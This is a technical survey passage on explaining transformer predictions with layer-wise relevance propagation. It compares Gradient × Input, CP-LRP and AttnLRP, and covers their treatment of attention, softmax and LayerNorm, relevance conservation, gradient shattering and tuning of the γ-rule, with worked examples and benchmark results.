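An attention head mixes values with weights that themselves depend on the tokens. If we scale all the tokens by λ, and ignore biases, the queries, keys and values grow by the same factor, but the attention logits grow by λ² because each is a product of a query and a key. Write $a_{ij}$ for the attention logit from token $i$ to token $j$, and $\bar a_i = \sum_j A_{ij}a_{ij}$ for the average logit under the attention weights. Differentiating the head's output at λ = 1 gives

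$$o_i + 2\sum_j A_{ij}\,(a_{ij} - \bar a_i)\,v_j$$

The sum is the covariance between logits and values under token $i$'s attention weights. Its factor of 2 comes from the queries and the keys, which each contribute one copy. The balance for the whole head is then

$$\sum R(\text{inputs}) = \sum_i R(o_i) + 2\sum_i \text{Cov}_i(a_i, v)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}$$

Ali and colleagues state this result for logits and tokens that average to zero. That assumption seems unnecessary, since both correction terms in their general formula are already covariances. Ali and colleagues expect the covariance to be non-zero in practice because the same tokens determine both the logits and the values.

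The familiar token with attention logits of 2, 1 and 0 shows how large the error can be. Suppose each value is a single number and $f$ is the head's output. In each row below, one token has a value of 1 and the other two have 0:

| Token with value 1 | Relevance that arrives | Relevance that Gradient × Input passes on |
|---|---|---|
| First (logit 2) | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Second (logit 1) | 0.24 | −0.04 |
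| Third (logit 0) | 0.09 | −0.19 |

The total nearly doubles in the first case and changes sign in the other two, so a head that attends strongly to tokens with large values gets too much weight in the explanation. Other heads get too little or count as evidence for the wrong side.

Switching from gradients to explicit LRP rules does not solve the problem. The ε-rule counts relevance twice in a whole matrix product, just as it does in a single product, as Achtibat and colleagues prove. For output entry $p$ of token $i$, $o_{ip} = \sum_j A_{ij}v_{jp}$, the rule treats the values as fixed when it scores the weights, and the weights as fixed when it scores the values:

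$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}v_{jp}}{o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip}), \qquad R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}v_{jp}}{o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip})$$

The fractions in either formula add up to one when summed over $j$, so the weights and the values each receive the entire relevance of the output. The proof also covers the z+-rule.

Each head contains two such products. If the softmax passes on the weights' relevance unchanged, the query-key product doubles it again, so a relevance of 1 becomes 3 after passing through the head. If half the relevance in each block enters the attention layer and the other half bypasses it, the total doubles with every block and reaches 4,096 times the logit after 12 blocks.

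### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's output $m$ to its input $z$. Addition conserves relevance, and both Gradient × Input and the ε-rule split it in proportion to the two terms:

$$R(z_i) = \frac{z_i}{z_i + m_i}\,R_i, \qquad R(m_i) = \frac{m_i}{z_i+m_i}\,R_i$$

If an entry of the token is 3 and the attention layer adds 1, three quarters of the relevance goes through the skip connection. If the layer adds −2.9 instead, a relevance of 2 splits into 60 for the skip connection and −58 for the layer, as it would in a linear neuron with the same contributions.

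Combined with LayerNorm, this split can make the total meaningless. Under Gradient × Input, the final LayerNorm leaves a total of nearly zero. The next residual connection may divide that into 5 for the bypass and −5 for the feed-forward layer. The LayerNorm at the entrance to the feed-forward layer then removes the −5, and a total of 5 continues towards the image. This total is unrelated to the logit and could just as well have been −5.

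Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, avoid the large opposing shares by using absolute values:

$$R(z_i) = \frac{|z_i|}{|z_i|+|m_i|}\,R_i$$

For values of 3 and −2.9, this rule divides a relevance of 2 into 1.02 and 0.98. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50, their rule scored 0.545 on insertion minus deletion, against 0.517 for an equal split and 0.510 for sending nothing through the bypasses that leave the features unchanged. They did not test transformers, where the bypass runs through the whole network and the choice may matter more. The rule keeps the shares stable, but it credits a layer that pushed an entry down as if it had pushed it up.

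Otsuki and colleagues also write that earlier work on transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, ignored residual connections. *XAI for Transformers* indeed gives no separate rule for them, but any gradient-based method splits relevance at an addition automatically, because the gradient flows back along both paths.

### Early attempts

The first relevance scores for attention came from machine translation, before transformers became standard in that field. Ding, Liu and colleagues applied LRP to a recurrent network with attention in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (2017) to find out why it dropped or repeated words. For a product of single activations, they gave each factor a share of the relevance in proportion to its size, $u/(u+u')$, so a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 would get 11% and 89%.

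This conserves relevance, but the shares are arbitrary, because making every value ten times larger and the next matrix ten times smaller changes the shares but not the prediction. The shares can also become very large. For example, factors of 0.5 and −0.49 get shares of 50 and −49. Achtibat and colleagues believe that the ordinary ε-rule, with its double counting, was applied to the attention product, and that relevance passed through the softmax unchanged, as it would through any activation function.

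*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) applied these rules to a transformer to rank its attention heads. It therefore propagated relevance back only as far as the heads and normalised the scores within each layer, which hides any error in the total. The ranking was still useful. In each layer, a few heads scored far above the rest, and many of those had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word.

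Going all the way to the input required a rule for the softmax. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, derived one from a Taylor expansion. For a function of $n$ inputs, they set the contribution of input $i$ to

$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}f_j(0) + x_i\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}$$

and then shared the relevance among the positive contributions. They used the same formula for LayerNorm and residual connections. The first term is the output for an input of all zeros, divided equally. For a softmax over $n$ logits, $f_j(0)$ is $1/n$, so even a logit of zero can receive relevance.

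That causes a problem when the ε-rule redistributes the logit's relevance. Suppose a logit of 0.001 is the sum of two contributions, 2 and −1.999, and gets a relevance of 0.5. The ε-rule multiplies each contribution by 0.5/0.001, which gives them relevances of 1,000 and −999.5. When Achtibat and colleagues used this softmax rule in their version of LRP for the language model Llama 2, the scores ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$, and the heatmap looked like random noise. Letting relevance skip the softmax had the same result. With stable rules, the scores lay between −4 and 4.

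The translation study may have been less affected, because it used the z+-rule for its linear layers. That rule keeps only positive contributions, which can't cancel. But Achtibat and colleagues left the complete method out of their benchmarks after it became unstable in preliminary tests.

### Conservative propagation

Ali and colleagues took a simpler route, which later work calls CP-LRP. They treat the two troublesome factors as constants while computing the explanation. Once the attention weights are fixed numbers, an attention head is a linear layer that maps values to outputs, and the ordinary rule applies:

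$$R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}v_{jp}}{\sum_m A_{im}v_{mp}}\,R(o_{ip})$$

The idea comes from earlier work on recurrent networks, where a gate multiplies a signal and LRP assigns all the relevance to the signal. Here the attention weight is the gate. In the three-token example, the token with a value of 1 now receives exactly the relevance that arrives (0.67, 0.24 or 0.09).

In LayerNorm, they hold the factor $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}$ constant. What remains is the subtraction of the mean, which is linear, and the constant factor cancels:

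$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\mathbb{1}_{ij} - \tfrac1D)}{x_j - \mu}\,R(y_j)$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Ali and colleagues write $N$, the number of tokens, in place of $D$. In a vision transformer, LayerNorm averages over the entries of one token, so the sums run over those entries, but the argument is the same. For the token with entries 1, 1, −1 and −1, the scores become 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to the full relevance of 1.

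Holding the factor constant began as a practical fix. Achtibat and colleagues later derived it from deep Taylor decomposition by expanding the normalisation around a token of all zeros, where each output depends only on its own input. Because this root point can be chosen freely, the derivation shows that the rule is consistent with deep Taylor decomposition, but not that it is the correct rule.

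Nobody has to program the fractions. They are what Gradient × Input computes when the constants block the gradient, and PyTorch has a command for that, `detach()`, which keeps a number's value but treats it as fixed during the backward pass. With square brackets around the detached terms, the two changes are

$$o_i = \sum_j [A_{ij}]\,v_j, \qquad y_j = \frac{x_j - \mu}{\big[\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}\,\big]}$$

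These changes leave the model's output the same. To explain a vision transformer, one makes them in every head and LayerNorm, including the final LayerNorm, and runs the backward pass from the chosen logit. Multiplying each initial token by its gradient and summing over the 768 entries gives the token's relevance. Some of the total relevance is assigned to the class token instead of a patch.

The two changes are not quite enough for a vision transformer, because its feed-forward layers use GELU. The gradient of GELU doesn't conserve relevance either. For an input of 1, Gradient × Input passes on 29% more relevance than arrives, and for an input of −1, it passes on about half with the wrong sign. According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues, left out the rule for this step. The remedy is a third detached term:

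$$\text{GELU}(x) = x\left[\frac{\text{GELU}(x)}{x}\right]$$

Arras and colleagues also suggest a test for the finished program. With all the model's biases set to zero, including LayerNorm's offsets, the relevance scores must add up to the logit. In normal use, some relevance is assigned to the biases, so the sum only approximately equals the logit.

### What the original experiments tested

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on two models, one that rates the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and one that recognises handwritten digits (MNIST). They plotted the sum of the scores against the model's output for each example. With CP-LRP, the points lay close to the diagonal, and they attributed the small deviations to biases. With Gradient × Input, the points lay far from it, and on the digits the sums tended to fall as the output rose.

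They then ran perturbation tests on nine datasets. Seven consist of text, one of molecules and one of the digits. The activation test is a form of insertion, with words or parts of a molecule or digit in place of pixels. The table shows four of the datasets (higher is better):

| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | BACE molecules | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
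| Constant attention weights only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Constant LayerNorm factor only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

The combined rules scored best on all nine datasets, and again in a second test that removes the least relevant parts first and measures how much the logits change.

Most of the gain comes from the LayerNorm rule. Holding only the attention weights constant made the activation score slightly worse than plain Gradient × Input on IMDB and BACE, and adding this step to the LayerNorm rule raised the score by 0.001 to 0.015. This fits the theory, in which LayerNorm removes nearly all of the total relevance while attention distorts it moderately. The experiments therefore give only weak support for ignoring how the attention weights are computed.

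These results are even weaker evidence about vision transformers. Each digit was a graph of superpixels linked to their neighbours, not an ordinary image, and the classifier was a two-layer Graphormer, a transformer for graphs. The gain over Gradient × Input was 0.006, from 0.942 to 0.948, reported without error margins. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a photograph or a standard vision transformer.

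Later tests filled part of this gap. Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between perturbation curves on 3,200 ImageNet photographs (random scores get about 0.01):

| Model | Gradient × Input | CP-LRP with the ε-rule |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | 0.80 | 2.53 |
| ViT-Large, 16-pixel patches | 1.20 | 4.96 |
| ViT-Large, 32-pixel patches | 0.98 | 4.07 |

So the repair helps much more on photographs than on the digits. The heatmaps were still noisy, but using the γ-rule in the linear layers improved them a great deal.

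Arras and colleagues tested language models on choosing between a singular and a plural verb. This choice should depend on the subject of the sentence, so relevance scores can be checked against a known answer. In the small version of GPT-2, the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens in 74% of cases with CP-LRP, but in only 26% with Gradient × Input, about the same as with random scores (28%).

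CP-LRP was also faster than Gradient × Input on SST-2, taking 0.012 seconds per explanation instead of 0.017, because the backward pass can skip the detached parts. The prediction itself took 0.024 seconds.

### No relevance for queries and keys

When attention weights are treated as constants, queries and keys receive no relevance. An explanation can then show which values a head passed on, but not why it attended to those tokens. A patch that affects the prediction only by steering attention towards other patches gets a score of zero. CP-LRP also cannot be used to study the neurons that produce queries and keys, as Achtibat and colleagues point out.

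The covariance term that broke conservation measures how the output would respond if the attention logits grew, which is a real effect in the model. CP-LRP restores the correct total by ignoring this effect and assigning all the relevance to the values, including any share that a fairer division would give to the queries and keys. A perfect conservation plot can't reveal this omission, because it shows only the total. AttnLRP gives the queries and keys a share by adding a rule that can pass relevance through the softmax without making it explode, as the early attempts did.

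## Passing relevance through the softmax: AttnLRP

CP-LRP does not account for how a head's attention weights are computed. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al.) also propagates relevance through these weights to the queries and keys. It needs a rule for each of the two products in an attention head and one for the softmax between them. The backward pass goes through the product of weights and values first, then the softmax, then the product of queries and keys, and finally the LayerNorm at the input of the attention layer.

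### Weights and values

Each entry of a head's output, $o_{ip} = \sum_j A_{ij}v_{jp}$, is a sum of products. AttnLRP shares the entry's relevance among these products in proportion to their size, as the ε-rule would, and then splits each product's share equally between its two factors:

$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip} + \varepsilon}\,R(o_{ip}), \qquad R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip} + \varepsilon}\,R(o_{ip})$$

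The 2 in the denominators removes the double counting of the plain ε-rule, so the weights as a whole get half of the relevance and the values get the other half.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from the Shapley value. If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 are the two players, and a missing player counts as zero, the product is 2 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever factor joins last adds 2, and each is last in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1, as in DeepSHAP with references of zero. With $N$ factors, the same argument gives each of them $1/N$ of the product. A Taylor expansion leads to the same result. Each factor times its gradient equals the full product, so these terms sum to $N$ times the product, and subtracting the excess in equal shares leaves $1/N$ of the product for each factor.

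The zero baseline is easier to defend for the value than for the weight, because a softmax never outputs a weight of zero. Suppose a head attends to three tokens, and one of them has a weight of 0.67 and a value of 1. Equal logits would give each token a weight of one third. If we use that as the baseline for the weight, the Shapley values are 0.17 for the weight and 0.50 for the value, whereas the equal split gives both 0.33. If the token's weight were exactly one third, all the credit would go to its value, as in CP-LRP.

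The split also depends on how a program groups its multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4, where the relevance to be split is the product, 24. If the program computes 2 · 3 first, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 · 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. This matters for linear attention, which has no softmax and so lets programmers group the multiplication of queries, keys and values either way. In a standard vision transformer, the softmax fixes the grouping, so the objection is weaker there.

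### The softmax

For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues use a linear approximation at the actual logits. Write $x_i$ for the logits of one query, $s_i$ for its attention weights and $R'_i$ for the relevance that has arrived at those weights. Raising a logit increases its own weight at the rate $s_i(1-s_i)$ and lowers every other weight $s_j$ at the rate $s_i s_j$. Each weight is therefore

$$s_j = s_j\Big(x_j - \sum_i s_i x_i\Big) + b_j$$

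where the bias $b_j$ is whatever the linear part leaves over. Every logit takes a share of $R'_j$ in proportion to its term in this sum, and the bias takes the rest. Adding up one logit's shares over all the weights gives the rule

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

The bracket is the relevance of an attention weight minus the relevance it would have if the total were divided in proportion to the weights. It is positive when the token's value supports the prediction more than the average value in the head does, so more attention to this token would strengthen the prediction.

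Logits of 2 and 1 give attention weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 arrive at these weights, the first logit gets 2 · (0.6 − 0.731) = −0.262 and the second gets 1 · (0.4 − 0.269) = 0.131. The first token has more relevance than the second, but its relevance is lower than its attention weight, so its high logit counts as evidence against the class under this rule. The two scores add up to −0.131, while the incoming relevance adds up to 1, so the bias absorbs the remaining 1.131.

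A linear approximation fails where the function bends sharply. With logits of 10 and 0, the first token gets nearly all the attention. If its attention weight receives a relevance of 1, its logit receives only 0.0005. Achtibat and colleagues point out that despite this saturation, the values still receive half of the relevance, so the head doesn't drop out of the explanation. But almost no relevance reaches the queries and keys, even though they determined which token gets the attention.

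You et al. describe the opposite case, in which large logits are nearly equal. If two logits are both 10 and their softmax outputs each have a relevance of 0.5, the rule assigns both logits zero relevance, yet setting either logit to zero would move almost all the attention to the other token. You et al. also object that LRP spreads relevance evenly over the inputs when the logits are uniform. That objection does not fit this rule if the logits are close to zero, because the factor $x_i$ then makes their relevance close to zero too.

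### Queries, keys and normalization

The logit $a_{ij}$ is again a sum of products, $q_{ir}k_{jr}/\sqrt{D_h}$ over the entries $r$, so AttnLRP applies the equal split a second time:

$$R(q_{ir}) = \sum_j \frac{q_{ir}k_{jr}/\sqrt{D_h}}{2\,a_{ij}+\varepsilon}\,R(a_{ij}), \qquad R(k_{jr}) = \sum_i \frac{q_{ir}k_{jr}/\sqrt{D_h}}{2\,a_{ij}+\varepsilon}\,R(a_{ij})$$

This step divides by the logit, which is often close to zero. The division causes no trouble because the softmax rule has just multiplied by the same logit, so the two operations cancel.

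The ε-rule then propagates relevance from the queries, keys and values back to the tokens. AttnLRP handles LayerNorm in the same way as CP-LRP, using a rule named the "identity rule" because it passes relevance unchanged through the division by the standard deviation.

In code, AttnLRP is a small change to CP-LRP. Instead of detaching the attention weights, one halves the gradient at both products. With square brackets around the detached term, as before, a product of $a$ and $b$ becomes

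$$\tfrac12\,ab + \big[\tfrac12\,ab\big]$$

which has the same value but half the gradient. The softmax needs no change at all, because Arras and colleagues prove that its rule is identical to Gradient × Input. On two language models, their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

### The relevance that the bias absorbs

Ali and colleagues argued that a rule for a non-linear layer should normally assign no relevance to a bias. Achtibat and colleagues agree for products and normalization, which output zero when their input is zero. They make an exception for the softmax because it outputs $1/N$ even when every logit is zero. This output can't come from the logits, so in their view it behaves like the bias of a linear layer and should likewise receive a share of the relevance.

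The analogy is good for small logits. For logits of 2 and 1, the bias terms are 0.53 and 0.47, close to the constant ½ expected from the argument. For logits of 4 and 0, however, they are 0.91 and 0.09. Unlike a linear layer's bias, which is learned in training and then fixed, these terms change with the image and include the approximation error.

One can also force the softmax to conserve relevance, and there are three obvious ways to do it. For the logits of 2 and 1 and incoming relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, they give very different answers:

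| Treatment of the bias | Logit of 2 | Logit of 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias keeps its share (AttnLRP) | −0.262 | 0.131 | −0.131 |
| The logits divide its share equally | 0.303 | 0.697 | 1 |
| Relevance skips the softmax | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Drop the bias and rescale the rest | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Dropping the bias reverses both signs, which Achtibat and colleagues warn about. With two logits, it would also give 2 and −1 however the incoming relevance was divided, so the result doesn't depend on which token was useful.

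The other two treatments fail one step later, as the early attempts did, when the query-key step divides by a logit close to zero. With logits of 1 and 0, which produce the same attention weights as before, dividing the bias equally gives the zero logit a relevance of 0.566, and skipping the softmax gives it 0.4. AttnLRP gives it zero relevance, which avoids the problem.

These divisions made the Llama 2 scores explode. The model had read an article on Mount Everest and had to say how high an expedition climbed in 1922. Achtibat and colleagues explained the digit that followed "8," in its answer. They used the AttnLRP rules everywhere except at the softmax, so the softmax treatment alone caused the explosion. AttnLRP itself highlighted the correct number in the article most strongly, while CP-LRP gave a lot of relevance to the marker at the start of the text and to unrelated words. This single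 example is little evidence of how often the two methods differ.

### Logits have no natural zero

In the worked case, adding 1 to both logits (making them 3 and 2) leaves the softmax unchanged but changes the relevances from −0.262 and 0.131 to −0.393 and 0.262. Subtracting 2 from the original logits (making them 0 and −1) gives relevances of 0 and −0.131, so the second logit now counts as evidence against the class instead of for it. The relevances sum to −0.131 in all three cases because the brackets in the softmax rule always add up to zero.

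The rule measures each logit from zero, but the softmax output depends only on the differences between logits. The linear layer that produces the keys usually has an offset, which adds the same amount to all the logits of a given query. Two vision transformers that differ only in their key offsets would therefore make identical predictions on every image, but AttnLRP would give their logits different relevances.

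In principle, this doesn't affect the heatmap. The query-key step divides each logit's relevance by the logit, leaving only the bracketed term, which doesn't depend on the shift. The keys' relevance still changes with the offset, but the ε-rule assigns the offset its own share as a bias and passes the rest to the tokens. If the constant ε is negligible, both models get the same token scores. Achtibat and colleagues use the ε-rule for these layers in vision transformers. Under the γ-rule, the offset would generally change the token scores.

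So the arbitrary zero matters mainly when interpreting the relevance of individual logits or keys. Saying "this attention logit counted against the class" is meaningless without a reference point, and the softmax does not define one. Subtracting each query's average logit first would set a reference point, but that is also a convention.

### Is relevance conserved?

Achtibat and colleagues count the relevance in the bias as preserved, citing Bach and colleagues, who treat a bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of one and include it in the sum. Arras and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AttnLRP, write instead that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance between its outputs and inputs, but they defend the rule with the same comparison to a bias.

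Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) reject that defence in *HiLRP*. Their method adapts LRP to vision transformers that use windows or otherwise change the original design, and by default it treats attention weights as constants. In their ablation, the softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, against 0.82 for CP-LRP. They conclude that AttnLRP produces a "contrast-enhanced heuristic" rather than a decomposition of the logit.

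The formulas show where the relevance goes. If we ignore the biases of the linear layers, a whole head passes on

$$\sum R(\text{inputs}) = \tfrac12\sum_i R(o_i) + \tfrac12\sum_i \text{Cov}_i(a_i, v)^\top g_i$$

where $g_i$ holds the relevance of each output entry divided by the entry itself. (Gradient × Input has the same two terms, with factors of 1 and 2.) The values get the first term, and the queries and keys share the second. In the familiar head with logits of 2, 1 and 0, suppose only the first token has a value of 1 and the others have 0. A relevance of 0.67 arrives and 0.47 continues, of which 0.33 goes to the value and 0.14 to the queries and keys. If only the second token has a value of 1, 0.24 arrives and 0.05 continues.

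Small losses of relevance compound over a deep network. If each of 12 blocks loses a tenth of the relevance it receives, 28% reaches the image, which is about what Nishankar and colleagues measured.

Both sides are right about the arithmetic but disagree about what counts as a bias. If one recorded the share of relevance that each softmax absorbs and printed it next to the heatmap, the total would match the logit, apart from the other biases. But at the measured ratio, the patch scores would still add up to only 2.9 for a logit of 10. The programmer also loses a useful check, because the softmax has no bias parameter, so setting the model's biases to zero no longer makes the scores add up to the logit.

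Some of the absorbed relevance seems to belong to the values. If all the tokens in a head have the same value vector, the output is that vector whatever the attention weights are. Only the values matter in this case, and CP-LRP assigns them all of the relevance. AttnLRP sends half of it to the attention weights, where the bias absorbs it. This loss begins with the equal split and its zero baseline, so it is not caused by the softmax rule alone.

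A low total does not prove that a heatmap is bad. Nishankar and colleagues found that the softmax rule located objects better on ViT-Base even as its conservation error more than doubled. In their comparison of complete methods, AttnLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 78% of images for ViT-Base, against 70% for HiLRP. For DeiT-B, which has the same design but different training, HiLRP led 90% to 84%. With 100 images per model, differences of this size could be due to chance. HiLRP's pixel scores also fall short of the logit. On the five hierarchical models in the main conservation test, they sum to between 0.13 and 0.77 of it, which HiLRP's developers attribute mostly to causes other than attention.

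### What the softmax rule adds in practice

For standard vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues themselves describe skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, as the efficient choice. It avoids the noise that gradients pick up in the softmax, and on ImageNet it cost only 1 to 3% of the faithfulness score. Where faithfulness matters more than speed, they suggest a different softmax rule for these models, which keeps only positive contributions:

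$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(J_{ji}x_i)^+}{\sum_k (J_{jk}x_k)^+ + b_j^+}\,R'_j$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the rate at which weight $j$ changes with logit $i$. In the worked example, this gives 0.254 and 0.119. The first logit's relevance changes sign, so whether that logit counts as supporting the prediction depends on which of the two variants is used.

The evidence for the softmax rule is stronger in language models. When Achtibat and colleagues replaced only the attention rules of CP-LRP with those of AttnLRP on Llama 2, the area between the perturbation curves rose from 1.72 to 2.09 on film reviews and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia text, about a fifth in both cases. New rules for the gated feed-forward layers brought further gains, but a standard vision transformer has no such layers.

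Other tests on text give a mixed picture. In the verb test of Arras and colleagues, the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens in these shares of cases:

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-2, small | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 69% | 88% |

They could not explain why GPT-2 differs from the other two families. You et al. reached the opposite result for BERT using a different measure, the change in output when one word is removed. CP-LRP's scores correlated better with these changes than AttnLRP's on two sets of film reviews. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be better in early ones. Removing one word at a time misses evidence that appears twice in the text, so this measure has its own bias, but the result shows that AttnLRP's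 softmax rule is not better on every measure.

In vision, some of the newest work keeps attention fixed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes relevance propagation as a game between two players who move backwards through the network, and it sends relevance through the values only. On ViT-Base, its best variant located objects better than all the methods it was compared with, including ones designed for transformers. Letting ordinary gradients flow through the whole attention layer instead lowered the localization score from 0.711 to 0.624. This drop suggests that opening the path through the softmax can do harm if the rules along it are poor, but it is not a test of AttnLRP, because ordinary gradients lack the equal split and count each product twice.

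### Relevance for queries, keys and other internal units

Of the two methods, only AttnLRP can explain why a head attended where it did. The two-token head from the discussion of GradientSHAP, in which one patch raises the logit difference from 0 to 4 and another raises the favoured token's value, shows how much credit it gives for steering attention:

| | Patch that changes the logit | Patch that changes the value | Sum |
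|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| CP-LRP | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AttnLRP | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

AttnLRP assigns the steering patch some relevance, but far too little, because the softmax is nearly saturated. If the logit difference rises only to 1, the patch gets 0.10, close to its Shapley value of 0.12. The value still gets only 0.37 instead of 0.62 because of the equal split.

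Achtibat and colleagues left the study of queries and keys in vision transformers to future work. They demonstrated their method on neurons in the feed-forward layers of a language model, Phi-1.5. They ranked the neurons by relevance for the sentence "Ice bears live in the", which the model completes with "Arctic". A neuron in layer 17 that is active in texts about cold places stood out. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, which AttnLRP had singled out for a sentence about sweets, the model continued with a candy store. Amplifying the second neuron might have been enough to produce this result, so the experiment illustrates the method better than it tests it.

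A backward pass can also start at an internal unit instead of a class logit. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) uses AttnLRP this way to find which pixels activate a given feature inside CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer with 24 blocks. It calls the resulting map the feature's instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF). The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a token as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In a transformer, the evidence for a feature may lie outside the patches where the feature is most active, so the usual practice of interpreting it by looking at those patches can mislead.

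Kim and colleagues labelled one feature "despair". It was most active on a patch of background, but its relevance lay on spilled pills. Another feature, in layer 22, seemed to fire at arbitrary places. Its relevance fell on three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and a digit 3 printed on a ball in a third, so they read it as a feature for "three". The method also works for features of the class token, which has no patch to look at.

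They tested the maps by adding patches to an empty image in order of relevance and recording how quickly the feature's activation returned. AttnLRP did best, slightly ahead of integrated gradients, and also beat KernelSHAP and the usual ranking by activation. They didn't compare it with CP-LRP, which can also start from an internal feature, so the result doesn't show that the softmax rule was responsible for AttnLRP's lead. When Kim and colleagues need one score per token, they take the length of its relevance vector, which removes the sign. The resulting map shows where a feature's evidence lies but not whether that evidence supports or opposes the activation, and its scores no longer add up to the activation.

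## Noise, position embeddings and hierarchical models

When AttnLRP uses the ε-rule in linear layers, it produces clean heatmaps for language models but noisy ones for vision transformers. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noise to gradient shattering, the tendency of gradients in deep networks to change erratically from one input to the next. LRP has the same problem because the ε-rule in a linear layer amounts to Gradient × Input.

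### Gradient shattering

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the effect on networks that take a single number as input. Each layer had 200 rectifier neurons, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. Balduzzi and colleagues moved the input from −2 to 2 in 256 steps and recorded the gradient of the output at each step. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one step did not help predict the gradient at the next.

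The reason is that a gradient adds up all the paths through neurons that are active for the given input. Each neuron is active for about half of all inputs. Of the neurons that are active for one input, only about half are therefore active for another, and every further layer halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common. Residual connections slow this decay because they are always open. Balduzzi and colleagues derived how the correlation between the gradients for two typical inputs falls with the number of layers $L$:

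| Network | Correlation | With 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No residual connections | $1/2^L$ | 0.00000006 |
| Residual connections | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.001 |
| Residual connections and batch normalization | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.2 |

This theory fits vision transformers only loosely. It describes rectifier networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. Transformers also have residual connections and normalization in every block, and gradients shatter least in networks that have both. Depth also cannot explain why Llama 2, with 32 blocks, has cleaner heatmaps than ViT-Base, with 12. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because text is discrete, but they did not test this. Another reason may be that a word's score sums thousands of entries, which averages out some noise, whereas image heatmaps often show single pixels.

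### Why the γ-rule helps

Whatever the source of the noise, the γ-rule limits how much a layer can amplify it. Take a neuron without a bias whose positive contributions add up to $P$ and whose negative ones add up to $-N$, with $P$ larger than $N$. If we ignore signs and add up the sizes of all the relevance scores that the neuron hands down, the total exceeds the incoming relevance by a factor of

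$$\frac{(1+\gamma)P + N}{(1+\gamma)P - N} \;<\; \frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}$$

Under the ε-rule, γ is zero and the factor grows without limit as $N$ approaches $P$. The factor stays below 41 with γ = 0.05 and below 9 with γ = 0.25. For the neuron from the introduction, with contributions of 3 and −2.9, the factor is 59 under the ε-rule, 24 with γ = 0.05 and 7.8 with γ = 0.25.

The γ-rule also makes the shares less sensitive to small changes in the image. If the contribution of 3 rises to 3.1, its share drops from 30 to 15.5 times the neuron's relevance under the ε-rule. With γ = 0.25, it drops only from 4.4 to 4.0 times.

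### Which γ to use

Achtibat and colleagues recommend different rules for different layers of a vision transformer:

| Layers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Patch embedding (technically a convolution) | γ-rule, γ = 0.25 |
| Linear layers outside attention | γ-rule, γ = 0.05 |
| Projections to queries, keys and values | ε-rule |
| Output projection of attention | ε-rule |

They found these settings by grid search, using the area between perturbation curves as the score. The candidates included the ε-rule, the z+-rule, the γ-rule with γ at 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25, and a rule that doubles the positive contributions and subtracts the negative ones. Including three ways of treating the softmax, the options they plotted give 1,500 combinations, and they describe the search as computationally demanding. The ε-rule was clearly best for attention's output projection. For queries, keys and values, the γ-rule did about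 as well as the ε-rule but gave very poor results more often.

The choice of γ matters much more than the choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. On ViT-Base, switching from the ε-rule everywhere to the tuned settings raised AttnLRP's score from 2.79 to 6.19 and CP-LRP's from 2.53 to 6.06. Some of this gain may come from fitting the settings to the test, since the search selected them by the same kind of score. But the gain is too large for that to explain all of it, and the same settings were also best for two ViT-Large models.

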